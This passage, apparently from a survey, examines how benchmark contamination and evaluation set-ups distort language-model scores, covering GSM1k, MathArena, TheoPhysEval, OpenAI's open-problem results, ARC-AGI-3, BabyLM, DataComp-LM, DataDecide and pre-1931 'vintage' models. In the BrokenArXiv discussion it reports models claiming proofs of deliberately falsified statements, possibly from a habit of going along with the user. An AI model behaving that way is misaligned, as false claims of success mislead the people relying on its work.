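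The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. A model that has memorised a GSM8K problem may do better on an altered version without having become better at mathematics. HumanEval, which tests programming, avoids this problem, but the researchers report its results only for the larger models. They also trained each version only once, so their error bars leave out variation between seeds. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so at 60% accuracy their formula gives a margin of about 3.7 points either way, as large as most of the gaps. That margin is probably too wide, because both copies answer the same questions. The gaps also mostly point in the same direction. The "clean" Qwen2.5 models may also have been trained on GSM8K during Alibaba's original pretraining, which would make the measured effect too small.

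Five copies of the leaked test items produced a gap of a few points, whereas Qwen2.5-Math gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from training with random rewards. The experiment shows that post-training can restore the effect of a leak after it seems to have faded, but not that this explains most of Qwen2.5-Math's gain.

### Controls for a new training method

The later version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing a method on several model families and including random or wrong rewards as a control. Rewarding correct answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 29.1 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4, so by this comparison only 7.7 points of the improvement depended on the rewards being correct. The gap is similar, at 6.3 points, between the final score of 78.5% and the untrained model's best score of 72.2%. Neither figure exactly measures what the model learned from correct rewards,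 since random and correct rewards may change a model in different ways.

One run with random rewards is also a poor control. In the OLMo2 experiments, a single run from the same checkpoint could have gained more than 60 points or almost none. Researchers need to run several seeds, and to test several model families because a habit such as code reasoning can help one family and harm another.

The remaining possible explanation is that the model is recalling the problems, which can be checked with a test written after the training corpus was collected. The test needs to resemble the original benchmark in content and difficulty. Otherwise, if training doesn't raise the score, the reason may only be that the problems are of a different kind. The 30 problems of AIME 2025 are closer to MATH-500 than random sums are, but each is worth 3.3 points, so a gain of 6 or 7 points is only about two problems.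 A new contest has to be combined with others to detect a gain of that size with any confidence.

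## Tests written after the training data was collected

A model cannot have copied the answer to a question written after its developer collected the training data. A tester who uses such questions does not need to search the training data or even have access to it. Developers often keep the cut-off date of their data secret, so the safest questions are those written after the model's release. The training data cannot contain copies or rewordings of these questions, but it may contain an older problem that happens to be equivalent.

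Researchers often compare a model's score on an old test with its score on a new one of the same kind. A gap between the scores can come from memorised items or from a difference in difficulty, as in OpenAI's overlap check for GPT-3, but researchers who write a new test can try to make it as hard as the old one.

### GSM1k and the drop from GSM8K

In 2024, the data company Scale AI paid people to write a second version of GSM8K, the set of school word problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, describe how they matched the new set, GSM1k, to the old one:

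1. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new problem of the same length, without help from a language model.
2. A second person solved the problem without seeing the intended answer. The researchers dropped it if the two answers differed, which left 1,419 of 2,108 problems, and a final audit left 1,375.
3. Models do worse with large numbers, and the new answers tended to be slightly larger. The researchers discarded problems until the answers were of similar size in both sets, leaving 1,205.

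They then used people to check how well the two sets matched. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, 14 other people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems, compared with 4.1 GSM8K problems, so the new set may be slightly easier. In a third check, two models trained on text from before GSM8K's release did about equally well on both sets. But one of them, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set, so its result is weak evidence about difficulty.

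The table gives some of the results, in per cent.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | 87.2 | 84.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 |

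For a model that gets half the problems right, the standard error of the drop is about two points, so chance could explain many of the small drops but not the largest ones. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k at almost every size. The strongest models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Models with large drops could still solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but got half of GSM1k right.

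Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the strongest models' scores dropped only slightly. These models may have learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen the test, or their developers may have been more careful to keep test problems out of the training data. The researchers lean towards the first reason, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

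But memorising test problems also raises a strong model's score by less. If a model can solve a share p of the problems unaided, and has memorised a share w of them regardless of difficulty, its score is p + w(1 − p). Memorising 16% of the test then adds 8 points when p is 50%, but only 1.6 points when p is 90%. GPT-4o's drop of 0.2 is therefore good evidence that its GSM8K score was about right, but only weak evidence that it had never seen the test.

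To find out whether leaked items caused the drops, the researchers measured the average log-probability per character that each model assigned to the GSM8K test set. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops (p = 0.03). The paper reports 0.36 as the rank correlation in one place and as its square in another. Either way, most of the variation in the drops remains unexplained.

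Some models did not fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned the test set a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose published corpus contains a few GSM8K items, assigned it a high probability and had almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaked items are only part of the explanation. Developers may also have collected similar problems for training, or chosen among checkpoints by their GSM8K scores.

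### Competitions with a date

Paying GSM1k's writers cost about $180,000. Mathematics competitions supply new problems every year for free, and their organisers already try to avoid repeating old ones. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on problems from seven sources, usually within hours or days of a contest, and collected four answers to each question.

They also compared the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, using human contestants' scores to estimate the difference in difficulty. Suppose the contestant who beat 90% of the field scored 60% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. A model that scores 50% on the 2025 problems should then score about 60% on the 2024 ones, and a score of 80% would suggest that the older problems were in its training data. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this method predicts, and Alibaba's QwQ-Preview-32B scored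 about 40 points higher. The gaps were much smaller for HMMT, a less well-known contest. The method assumes that differences in difficulty between editions affect people and models equally, but an error in that assumption is unlikely to explain a 40-point gap for one model.

A new contest can still contain old problems. Balunovic and colleagues found that 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, and 1 of the 30 from HMMT, had already appeared online in a similar form. Most were easy, and the researchers think they made no difference to the overall results. The contest must also be newer than the training data of the model being tested. GPT-5 scored 95.0% on AIME 2025, but OpenAI released it months after the contest, so its training data may have included the problems. MathArena marks such cases on its leaderboard.

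The samples are small. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% over four contests, and the researchers give a margin of error of 2.4 points either way. They calculated this margin as if the model's four answers to each question were independent. If the model usually gets all four answers right or all four wrong, the margin for other problems of this kind is closer to 5 points.

Scores have since risen by more than small samples can explain. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the later development of MathArena, reports that the best model available before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad scored under 5% on its proofs. On the 2026 problems, GPT-5.4 scored 95% and GPT-5.5 scored 98%. Models had become much better at olympiad proofs, and they could not have produced the new ones from memorised solutions to earlier contests.

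### Unpublished calculations in physics

Researchers can also use problems whose answers have never been published. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 such problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A leading expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one. The answers are numbers that a model could not easily guess, and each AI agent attempted each problem once with web access and once without.

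| Agent's model | Solved with the web | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web access, GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem, which asked for an equation that produces a given curve and which no model solved. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers as wrong, but the specialists then found mistakes in their own solutions. With 50 problems and one run, 49 correct answers are compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to almost 100%. The problems are also not all independent. With web access, GLM made a sign error early in a set of linked problems, which largely explains why it did better without the web.

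Most contributors took a problem from one of their recent papers and changed it so that the old answer no longer applied, so the answers were new but the methods usually were not. In one case, the paper dealt with a black string in five dimensions and the new problem was about four. The agent had to adapt the equations, write a program to solve them numerically and deal with singular points at the ends. Gemini and GLM used the paper's five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer, as a system that merely copied would.

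Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, meaning that they extend a known result with known techniques. Removing web access had only a small effect, so they infer that the models had memorised much of the physics literature. GPT-6 Astra's score is therefore strong evidence that it can apply methods from its corpus to new cases. It is much weaker evidence of how the model would do in a field with few papers. The researchers also can't rule out some leakage, because a few contributors had used AI tools to work out their solutions.

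### Open problems and the number of attempts

Unlike an unpublished problem, an open problem has no known answer, so a model that solves one cannot be repeating a solution, unless the problem had already been settled in some forgotten paper. In May 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. An unreleased model had found the disproof during an evaluation. That summer, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results on ten problems where there had been no progress on the main question for at least a decade.

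Open problems rule out copied answers more completely than any other kind of test. They also need no answer key, because experts or a proof-checking program can verify each step of a proof. These results show that a pretrained model can reach conclusions that no document in its corpus contained. The corpus may still have mattered a lot, since it may have included all the techniques and partial results that a proof combines. The results also don't show how hard the problems were, because a question can stay open for ten years for lack of interest.

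They also don't give a success rate. OpenAI described its ten results as a selection, and Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI said each had cost under $2,000 but didn't say how many problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. Solving ten problems out of twelve would be a much greater achievement than solving ten out of 5,000.

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, so it produced manuscripts on about 9% of them. Some manuscripts report progress rather than a full solution, so the share of problems solved outright is lower. Errors have affected this figure less so far. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company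 withdrew three manuscripts within a day.

A rate like this also depends on how many attempts the model gets. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from one prompt to one agent. Repeated attempts therefore probably did not inflate the 9% much. The choice of the 4,000 problems matters more. OpenAI drew up the list, and a list of more famous or more neglected problems could have given a quite different figure.

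Comparing models would require a list of problems fixed in advance, the same budget for each problem and a rule for what counts as solved. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a fixed set of open problems, graded by importance and intended partly as a "denominator" for such comparisons. First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, used ten research problems whose authors had held back their own solutions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports running an internal model on all ten, so readers can count the failures as well as the successes. But once models have solved the easier problems on a fixed list of open ones, only the harder ones remain, and the success rate on those would fall without any model getting worse.

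### ARC-AGI-3 and its two set-ups

Results on new items still depend on the evaluation set-up, as ARC-AGI-3 shows. The ARC Prize Foundation released this test in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs to complete each level, compared with people on their first attempt (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). People could solve every game, while the leading models in March scored under 1%.

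By November, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%, but scores on this test depend heavily on the set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and at most 62.7% with the standard one. In the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it writes between actions. The adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning and compresses long histories instead of losing them.

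The table gives GPT-6 Astra's scores in per cent. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much the model reasons.

| Effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Both columns show the same model playing the same games. Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 points in the standard set-up but less than 1 in the adapted one. The effect of effort therefore depends on the set-up, and a researcher who used only one would reach a conclusion about the model's need for reasoning that does not hold in general.

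The two set-ups also make progress over time hard to judge. ARC Prize's table of results lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.8% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. The July score came from the official set-up of the time, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 keep its reasoning, the company reported a score above the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had in the official table. The fairer comparison for September is GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in the standard set-up, which is still a very large gain for two months, at about 55 points rather than 92.

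ARC Prize now reports both scores and treats them as measures of different things. The standard set-up gives every developer's model the same interface, while the adapted one lets a model use the memory features its developer built for it. The adapted score is more useful for judging what a model can achieve in practice, and the standard score is better for comparing models under equal conditions, though it partly measures how well each model takes notes.

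### Familiar formats and used-up tests

Training on a test's task can still raise a model's score when the items are new but of a familiar type. If practice on school word problems raises a model's GSM8K and GSM1k scores equally, a model that does as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K may still have had a great deal of practice. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* makes a similar point about the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Google's Deep Think had already solved olympiad problems of medium difficulty in a certain style, so solving new ones of that sort revealed little more about it. ARC-AGI-3's games were new to the models of September, but its format had been public since March, and developers could have trained on similar games.

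Two MathArena tests, both based on recent mathematics papers, show how much the type of question matters when all the items are new. ArXivMath asks for a result, while BrokenArXiv asks the model to prove a statement that researchers have altered to make it false. A model passes BrokenArXiv if it does not claim to have a proof. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66% on ArXivMath and 16% on BrokenArXiv, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58% and 4.5%. GPT-5.5 did about equally well on both, at 74% and 72%. The low BrokenArXiv scores may reflect a habit of going along with the user more than a lack of mathematical ability, but testing with ArXivMath alone would not have revealed this weakness.

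Difficulty also varies between editions. GPT-5.5 scored 74% on the ArXivMath questions from January to April 2026. On the June edition it scored 84%, according to MathArena figures that *TCSAlgBench* (2026) reproduces. The model was the same and the June questions were newer, so the rise must come from easier questions or from chance. Nobody can tell which, because the first set has about 100 questions and ArXivMath has fewer contestants to calibrate against than AIME.

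Finally, a test may stop being new to later models once it has been used or published. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first and set aside some unused problems in case it leaked, since testing a commercial model means sending it the questions. Chandra and colleagues published all 50 of their physics problems, and the solution to one appeared in a paper soon after the experiments. Later models may have trained on that paper, so their scores can't be interpreted in the same way as GPT-6 Astra's. MathArena replaces its tests to address this problem. Of those in its 2025 paper, it still actively maintains only Project Euler, a website that keeps adding new problems.

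## Models trained on known and controlled data

A new test can show that a model solves unfamiliar problems, but not whether the algorithm or the corpus is responsible. To find out, researchers have to train models that differ in only one of the two. Linzen proposed standard pretraining corpora for this purpose in 2020. Several groups have since run controlled experiments, though with models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

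### BabyLM's word limit

BabyLM is a yearly competition to train the best language model on about as much text as a child encounters. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) set the rules for the first round, which came closest to Linzen's proposal. In two of its three tracks, every entrant had to use the same released corpus, which had 10 million words in one track and 100 million in the other.

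Since 2024, entrants have been free to bring their own text. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, give the current rules for the two main tracks:

- The training text may contain at most 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in Strict-Small.
- Counting repeats, a model on the leaderboard may read at most 1 billion words in Strict and 100 million in Strict-Small. This usually means ten passes through the corpus.
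- A larger outside model may write training text or rate the entrant's output. Its text counts towards the limit, and it may not share its weights or its probabilities.

GPT-BERT, which combines BERT's masked-word prediction with GPT's next-word prediction, won the 2024 BabyLM Challenge. Its developers shifted the masked-word predictions by one position so that the network predicts the next token in both tasks. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024) report in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* that it averaged 75.7 on the Strict track's tests, against 64.8 for the best baseline.

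The 10.9-point lead cannot be credited to the new objective alone, because GPT-BERT's developers also added text suited to some of the tests, and the baseline's training was unstable. Across all the entries, scores rose with the amount of computation (p < 0.01), and one team made 72 passes through its data. Winning is also weak evidence that each part of a design helped. According to Hu and colleagues, later work reached a score similar to the 2023 winner's without the changes that distinguished that winner from the model it built on.

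The organisers introduced the limit on repeated passes through the data in 2025 and retrained GPT-BERT under it, on the standard corpus, as a baseline. The table gives some of the Strict results from *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025). "Human-likeness" covers measures such as how well a model's predictions match people's reading times.

| Model | Language tasks | Human-likeness | Average |
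|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, half masked words and half next words | 62.7 | 24.2 | 43.5 |
| GPT-BERT, mostly next words | 62.0 | 22.5 | 42.3 |
| GPT-BERT, mostly masked words | 63.0 | 18.5 | 40.8 |
| GPT-2, standard training | 55.4 | 17.1 | 36.2 |
| Simple Diffusion (winner, language tasks) | 58.4 | 12.6 | 35.5 |
| CLASS-IT (winner, human-likeness) | 52.9 | 20.4 | 36.6 |

GPT-BERT therefore kept its lead without its developers' own text or dozens of passes, which is much better evidence for the design than its victory in 2024. Its advantage over GPT-2 still partly reflects the training settings, because the organisers trained GPT-2 naively, with a much lower learning rate and smaller batches. The three GPT-BERT rows are a cleaner comparison because only the mixture of exercises differs, but the best mixture depends on how the models are evaluated. The scores in the table come from predicting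 masked words. When the organisers scored the same models by next-word prediction, the version trained mostly on next words did best, at 43.4.

Charpentier and colleagues found no strong link between computation and score in the 2025 Strict track. The new limit should have weakened the link, but the track had only seven models from four teams, too few to show much.

A win supports the claim that a design learns better from at most 100 million words, as measured by these tests, some of which involve fine-tuning. It does not show that the design would also win with trillions of words. The rule on outside models weakens even the narrower claim. Llama 3.1, for example, was on the approved list in 2025 and was itself trained on trillions of tokens, and some of what it learned can reach the entrant through the text it generates. So far this has brought little advantage. In 2025, when such entries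 had their own track, none beat the models in the Strict track.

Even when the training corpus is fixed, the evaluation set-up can also mislead. In 2024, many entrants reported scores of 60% to 70% on EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge in which guessing gives 50%. The testing program always chose the same option when a model assigned both the same probability. When ties were broken at random, most of these scores fell to between 50% and 60%.

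### The gain from data alone

In *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), entrants choose the training text, and the organisers fix the network and the training settings. They supply 240 trillion tokens of web text to select from and test the resulting models on 53 tasks. Entrants can work at five scales, from a model with 412 million weights trained on 8.2 billion tokens to one with 6.9 billion weights trained on 276 billion tokens.

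To build their own best corpus, DCLM-Baseline, they extracted the text from web pages, removed spam and duplicates, and kept the 10% of documents that a small classifier rated highest. The table compares it with FineWeb-Edu, an existing collection of educational web pages. CORE is an average over 22 tasks on which guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

| Corpus | Training tokens | CORE | MMLU |
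|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 140 billion | 38.7 | 26.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 140 billion | 44.1 | 38.3 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 280 billion | 41.9 | 37.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 280 billion | 48.9 | 50.8 |

All four models have about 7 billion weights. At 280 billion training tokens, the model trained on the better corpus scored 13.5 points higher on MMLU than the model trained on the other corpus. The model trained on 140 billion tokens of the better corpus also did slightly better than the one trained on 280 billion tokens of the other.

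Small decisions about the data had large effects. Changing only the examples of good documents used to train the classifier raised the CORE score from 34.7 to 41.0. The best examples combined instructions and their answers with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Wikipedia text, the more obvious choice, gave a score of 35.7.

The better corpus may also contain more text that resembles test questions, because its filter favours instructions and short explanations. Godey and colleagues found that the similar classifier behind OLMo2's data favoured such text. Li and colleagues checked for leaked test items by removing them and retraining, which OpenAI could not afford to do with GPT-3. They deleted the question and answer text from every page that contained an MMLU question and one of its options, and did the same for HellaSwag. The MMLU score rose from 51.8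 to 52.7 and the HellaSwag score from 77.9 to 78.4.

The corpus produced the 13.5-point gain, because nothing else changed. Copied questions do not explain the gain, since they were deleted, but the corpus could still have contained reworded versions, or other questions and answers that gave the model practice. Fine-tuning both models on the same multiple-choice questions before the test, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, would show how much of the gain came from practice.

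The effect of adding a data source also depends on the rest of the corpus. Li and colleagues replaced a third of each of several web corpora with Wikipedia, books, code and similar sources, which developers generally regard as high-quality. This raised the CORE score by 2.2 points for C4, the corpus used to train T5, and by 1.4 points for RefinedWeb, which is more carefully filtered, but lowered it by 1.2 points for DCLM-Baseline.

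### Predicting the larger run from the smaller

Training a large model on every corpus would take too much compute, so developers compare corpora on small models and assume that the ranking will hold. Li and colleagues tested ten ways of selecting data at several scales. The correlation with results at 7 billion weights was 0.84 for models with about 400 million weights, 0.96 for 1.4 billion and 0.98 for 2.8 billion. The first figure is imprecise because it is based on only ten points, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.4 to 0.96.

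Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, examined the same assumption with many more corpora. They trained models on 25 corpora, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights, with three seeds each, which makes 1,050 models. At the largest size all three seeds ran to the end, while at smaller sizes the second and third stopped after using a quarter of the largest run's budget or less. For every pair of corpora, they asked whether the small models picked the one that gave the better large model on average:

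decision accuracy = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs.

Models with 150 million weights were right for about 80% of the 300 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model was trained on 100 tokens per weight, so training computation grows with the square of model size. Training a model with 150 million weights therefore takes about 2% of the computation needed for one with 1 billion (0.15² ≈ 0.02).

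Some of the missing 20% is probably due to noise in the results at the largest size, which serve as the answer key. For some corpora, the standard deviation between seeds at that size reached 2 points on most tasks. With that much variation, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the "better" of two similar corpora may have won by luck. But a corpus that is ahead at one size can also really fall behind at another, and a ranking from a single small size cannot predict this. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating the trend over several sizes, and none led to better decisions for the same amount of computation.

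How well the ranking carries over depends heavily on the test. Very small models predicted the results on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only models that predicted better than chance were partly trained copies of the largest ones. It also depends on the metric. Small models solve almost none of the programming exercises in MBPP and HumanEval, so their accuracy does not show which corpus is better. When Magnusson and colleagues instead used the probability that the model gave to the correct program, decision accuracy rose from near chance to about 80%. The same change did not help with two mathematics tests.

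### Models with no text after 1930

A corpus can also end at a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. Researchers call such models "vintage" language models. They allow some experiments that training on the modern web would spoil, because the web already contains the answers. Researchers can test whether a vintage model anticipates events or inventions after its cutoff, or whether it can learn a skill that did not exist before then.

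Levine and colleagues tested vintage models of increasing size on Python programming. They gave the models a few Python functions as examples, then problems from HumanEval with 100 attempts at each. The models solved a few, and larger ones solved slightly more. All the correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the most striking case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. When asked for the decoding function, the model wrote the same code with a minus sign in place of a plus.

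Levine and colleagues take this as a hint that the model understands inverse functions. The evidence is weak, because a model that copies the example and makes small random changes could also produce the minus sign within 100 attempts. Their comparison with modern models is more informative. For each vintage model, they trained one with the same network on web text, and these modern models did much better. Since the networks were the same, nearly all the skill at Python depended on the corpus.

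Talkie, the project's largest model, has a "modern twin" built with the same network and the same amount of computation. The project's download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, provides the twin for controlled comparisons. Talkie scored about as well as its twin on understanding language and working with numbers but worse on knowledge. Leaving out questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

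The twins' training texts differ in more than date, however. The old corpus comes from scanned pages, and the software that turns scans into text makes many mistakes. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. The two corpora also cover different subjects. Part of talkie's remaining deficit may therefore come from misread letters or a shortage of some topics, rather than from a lack of modern knowledge.

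A test's modern wording can also lower the score of a model trained on old text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM, a model with 7 billion weights trained on a corpus that ends in 1913. They kept the HellaSwag items about timeless activities such as cooking and fishing, then had Claude rewrite some of them in the style of the 1800s. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

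| Model | Corpus ends | Modern wording | Old wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Talkie | 1930 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 32.3 | 36.0 |

GPT-2 XL's lead over TypewriterLM shrinks from 12.0 points to 1.2. The second column covers only 2,048 of the 5,362 items in the first, so the selection may have changed the difficulty, but that would not explain why the modern models got worse while most of the old ones improved. The standard score, when used as a measure of common sense, partly measures how familiar a model is with present-day English.

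### How later text gets in

Levine and colleagues describe vintage models as free of contamination by construction. That holds only if the corpus contains no text from after its cutoff date, and they found that talkie's contained some. When asked about 1936, an earlier version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president and listed some of his laws. Talkie itself could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

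Text written after the cutoff date can enter the training data in several ways. Old books carry modern introductions and footnotes, libraries add stamps and catalogue entries, and modern transcription software sometimes inserts facts that are not in the original. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and traced both leaks to journals. Their source dated a journal by its first issue, so later volumes of a series founded before 1913 passed the filter.

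Leaks were measured by asking several models about historical events and having Gemini judge the answers. An event counted as recalled if the model gave correct information beyond what the question contained, even without the right year.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger instruction set | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
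| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The last row provides almost no evidence about leaks, because TimeCapsuleLLM could hardly recall anything from its own period either. Even for talkie, a low rate does not prove that the corpus is clean. Under a stricter rule that also required the right year, talkie's rate for later events was 0.0%, although its developers had already found that it could produce information about the post-war world.

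Luo and colleagues also measured how improbable each model found a description of an event and its year, in bits per byte:

surprise = −log₂ p(description and year) / length in bytes.

This measure rose around the cutoff for the vintage models and stayed higher afterwards, while it was flat for a modern Llama model. The vintage models had evidently not been trained on much text from after the cutoff, but an average over many events could miss a few leaked pages.

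Post-training can also introduce modern influences into a model trained on old text. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this gave it some modern habits. Luo and colleagues post-trained TypewriterLM only on answers whose words, apart from common ones such as "the", came from a passage written before 1913. Testers can avoid the problem by using the base model.

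How much a leak matters depends on the experiment. A few pages about the 1930s would ruin a test of whether talkie can predict Roosevelt's presidency, but not a test of whether it can learn Python.

Other groups have built series of models whose training data end at successive dates. Most are for economic forecasting, where a model trained on text about the outcome is useless. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918, lists several such series, including ChronoGPT, which has a checkpoint for every year from 1999 to 2024. These series could help date contamination. If scores on a test jumped in the year after its publication but scores on similar new tests did not, leaked items would be the likely cause.

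Researchers can also remove particular kinds of content from a corpus. DataDecide's 25 corpora include versions of Dolma, the Allen Institute's open corpus, without code, without mathematics and code, without Reddit, and without Flan, a collection of tasks rewritten as instructions. Comparing models trained with and without Flan is a direct way to measure the effect of training on test-like tasks. But the remaining web pages may still contain exercises or code, and because the total number of tokens stays the same, removing one source means training on more of the others.

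### Open corpora and the work of searching them

Pythia and OLMo were released with their training data and with checkpoints from during training. Razeghi and colleagues needed such access to training data to compare common and rare numbers. According to Magnusson and colleagues, Pythia was the first model family to offer a controlled comparison of two corpora. With OLMo's checkpoints, outside researchers can change the data partway through training, as Bordt and colleagues did with test items. Nobody has to foresee these questions when the model is built, which is a large advantage over a single planned experiment.

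Researchers still have to search a published corpus to find out whether it contains test items, and these corpora are enormous. DCLM-Baseline alone has 3.8 trillion tokens. A search by meaning has to compare every test item with every passage, and Spiesberger and colleagues managed this for only 1% of OLMo3's pretraining data. OLMo3's developers overlooked the copied ZebraLogic puzzles even though they had full access to the data. A search also cannot show whether a duplicate raised the score, but researchers can use the results to decide which training experiments are worth running.

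### Cost, scale and secret corpora

The experiments take a lot of computing time for what they cover. One run at DataComp-LM's smallest scale takes about 26 hours on an Nvidia H100, a processor for training AI, and one at the largest takes 7,300. DataDecide used about 820,000 processor hours, or 94 years on a single processor, and its largest models have only 1 billion weights. Other researchers need not repeat this training, because Magnusson and colleagues released all the DataDecide models, including more than 30,000 checkpoints, and anyone can run a new test on them without pretraining.

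Scale is the more serious objection. DataDecide's largest runs used about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of what Meta used for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. There is fairly good evidence that rankings of corpora carry over when computation increases by up to a few hundred times, but little evidence on whether they would survive a further increase of a thousand times or more. Li and colleagues could not train models beyond 7 billion weights or properly measure variation between runs.

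The evidence on algorithms suggests the opposite. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM depended on scale even among Gundlach and colleagues' small models, so an algorithm that wins at BabyLM's scale could lose its lead, or extend it, at a larger one. A developer can train models at a few intermediate sizes to see whether the gap is stable. This takes less compute than a full-scale run, but it would miss a reversal beyond the largest size tested.

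Most people use models whose training corpora are secret. Li and colleagues point out that even the developers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, whose weights anyone can download, describe their training data only in outline. No experiment on DCLM-Baseline can show how much of GPT-6 Astra's score comes from its algorithm and how much from its data, and only OpenAI could run the comparison needed to find out. Controlled experiments can still show how large a difference one cause can produce. With the same network, settings and number of tokens, changing the corpus changed the MMLU score by 13.5 points. If two commercial models differ by that much and their developers keep the data secret, the gap is not evidence that either has the better algorithm.
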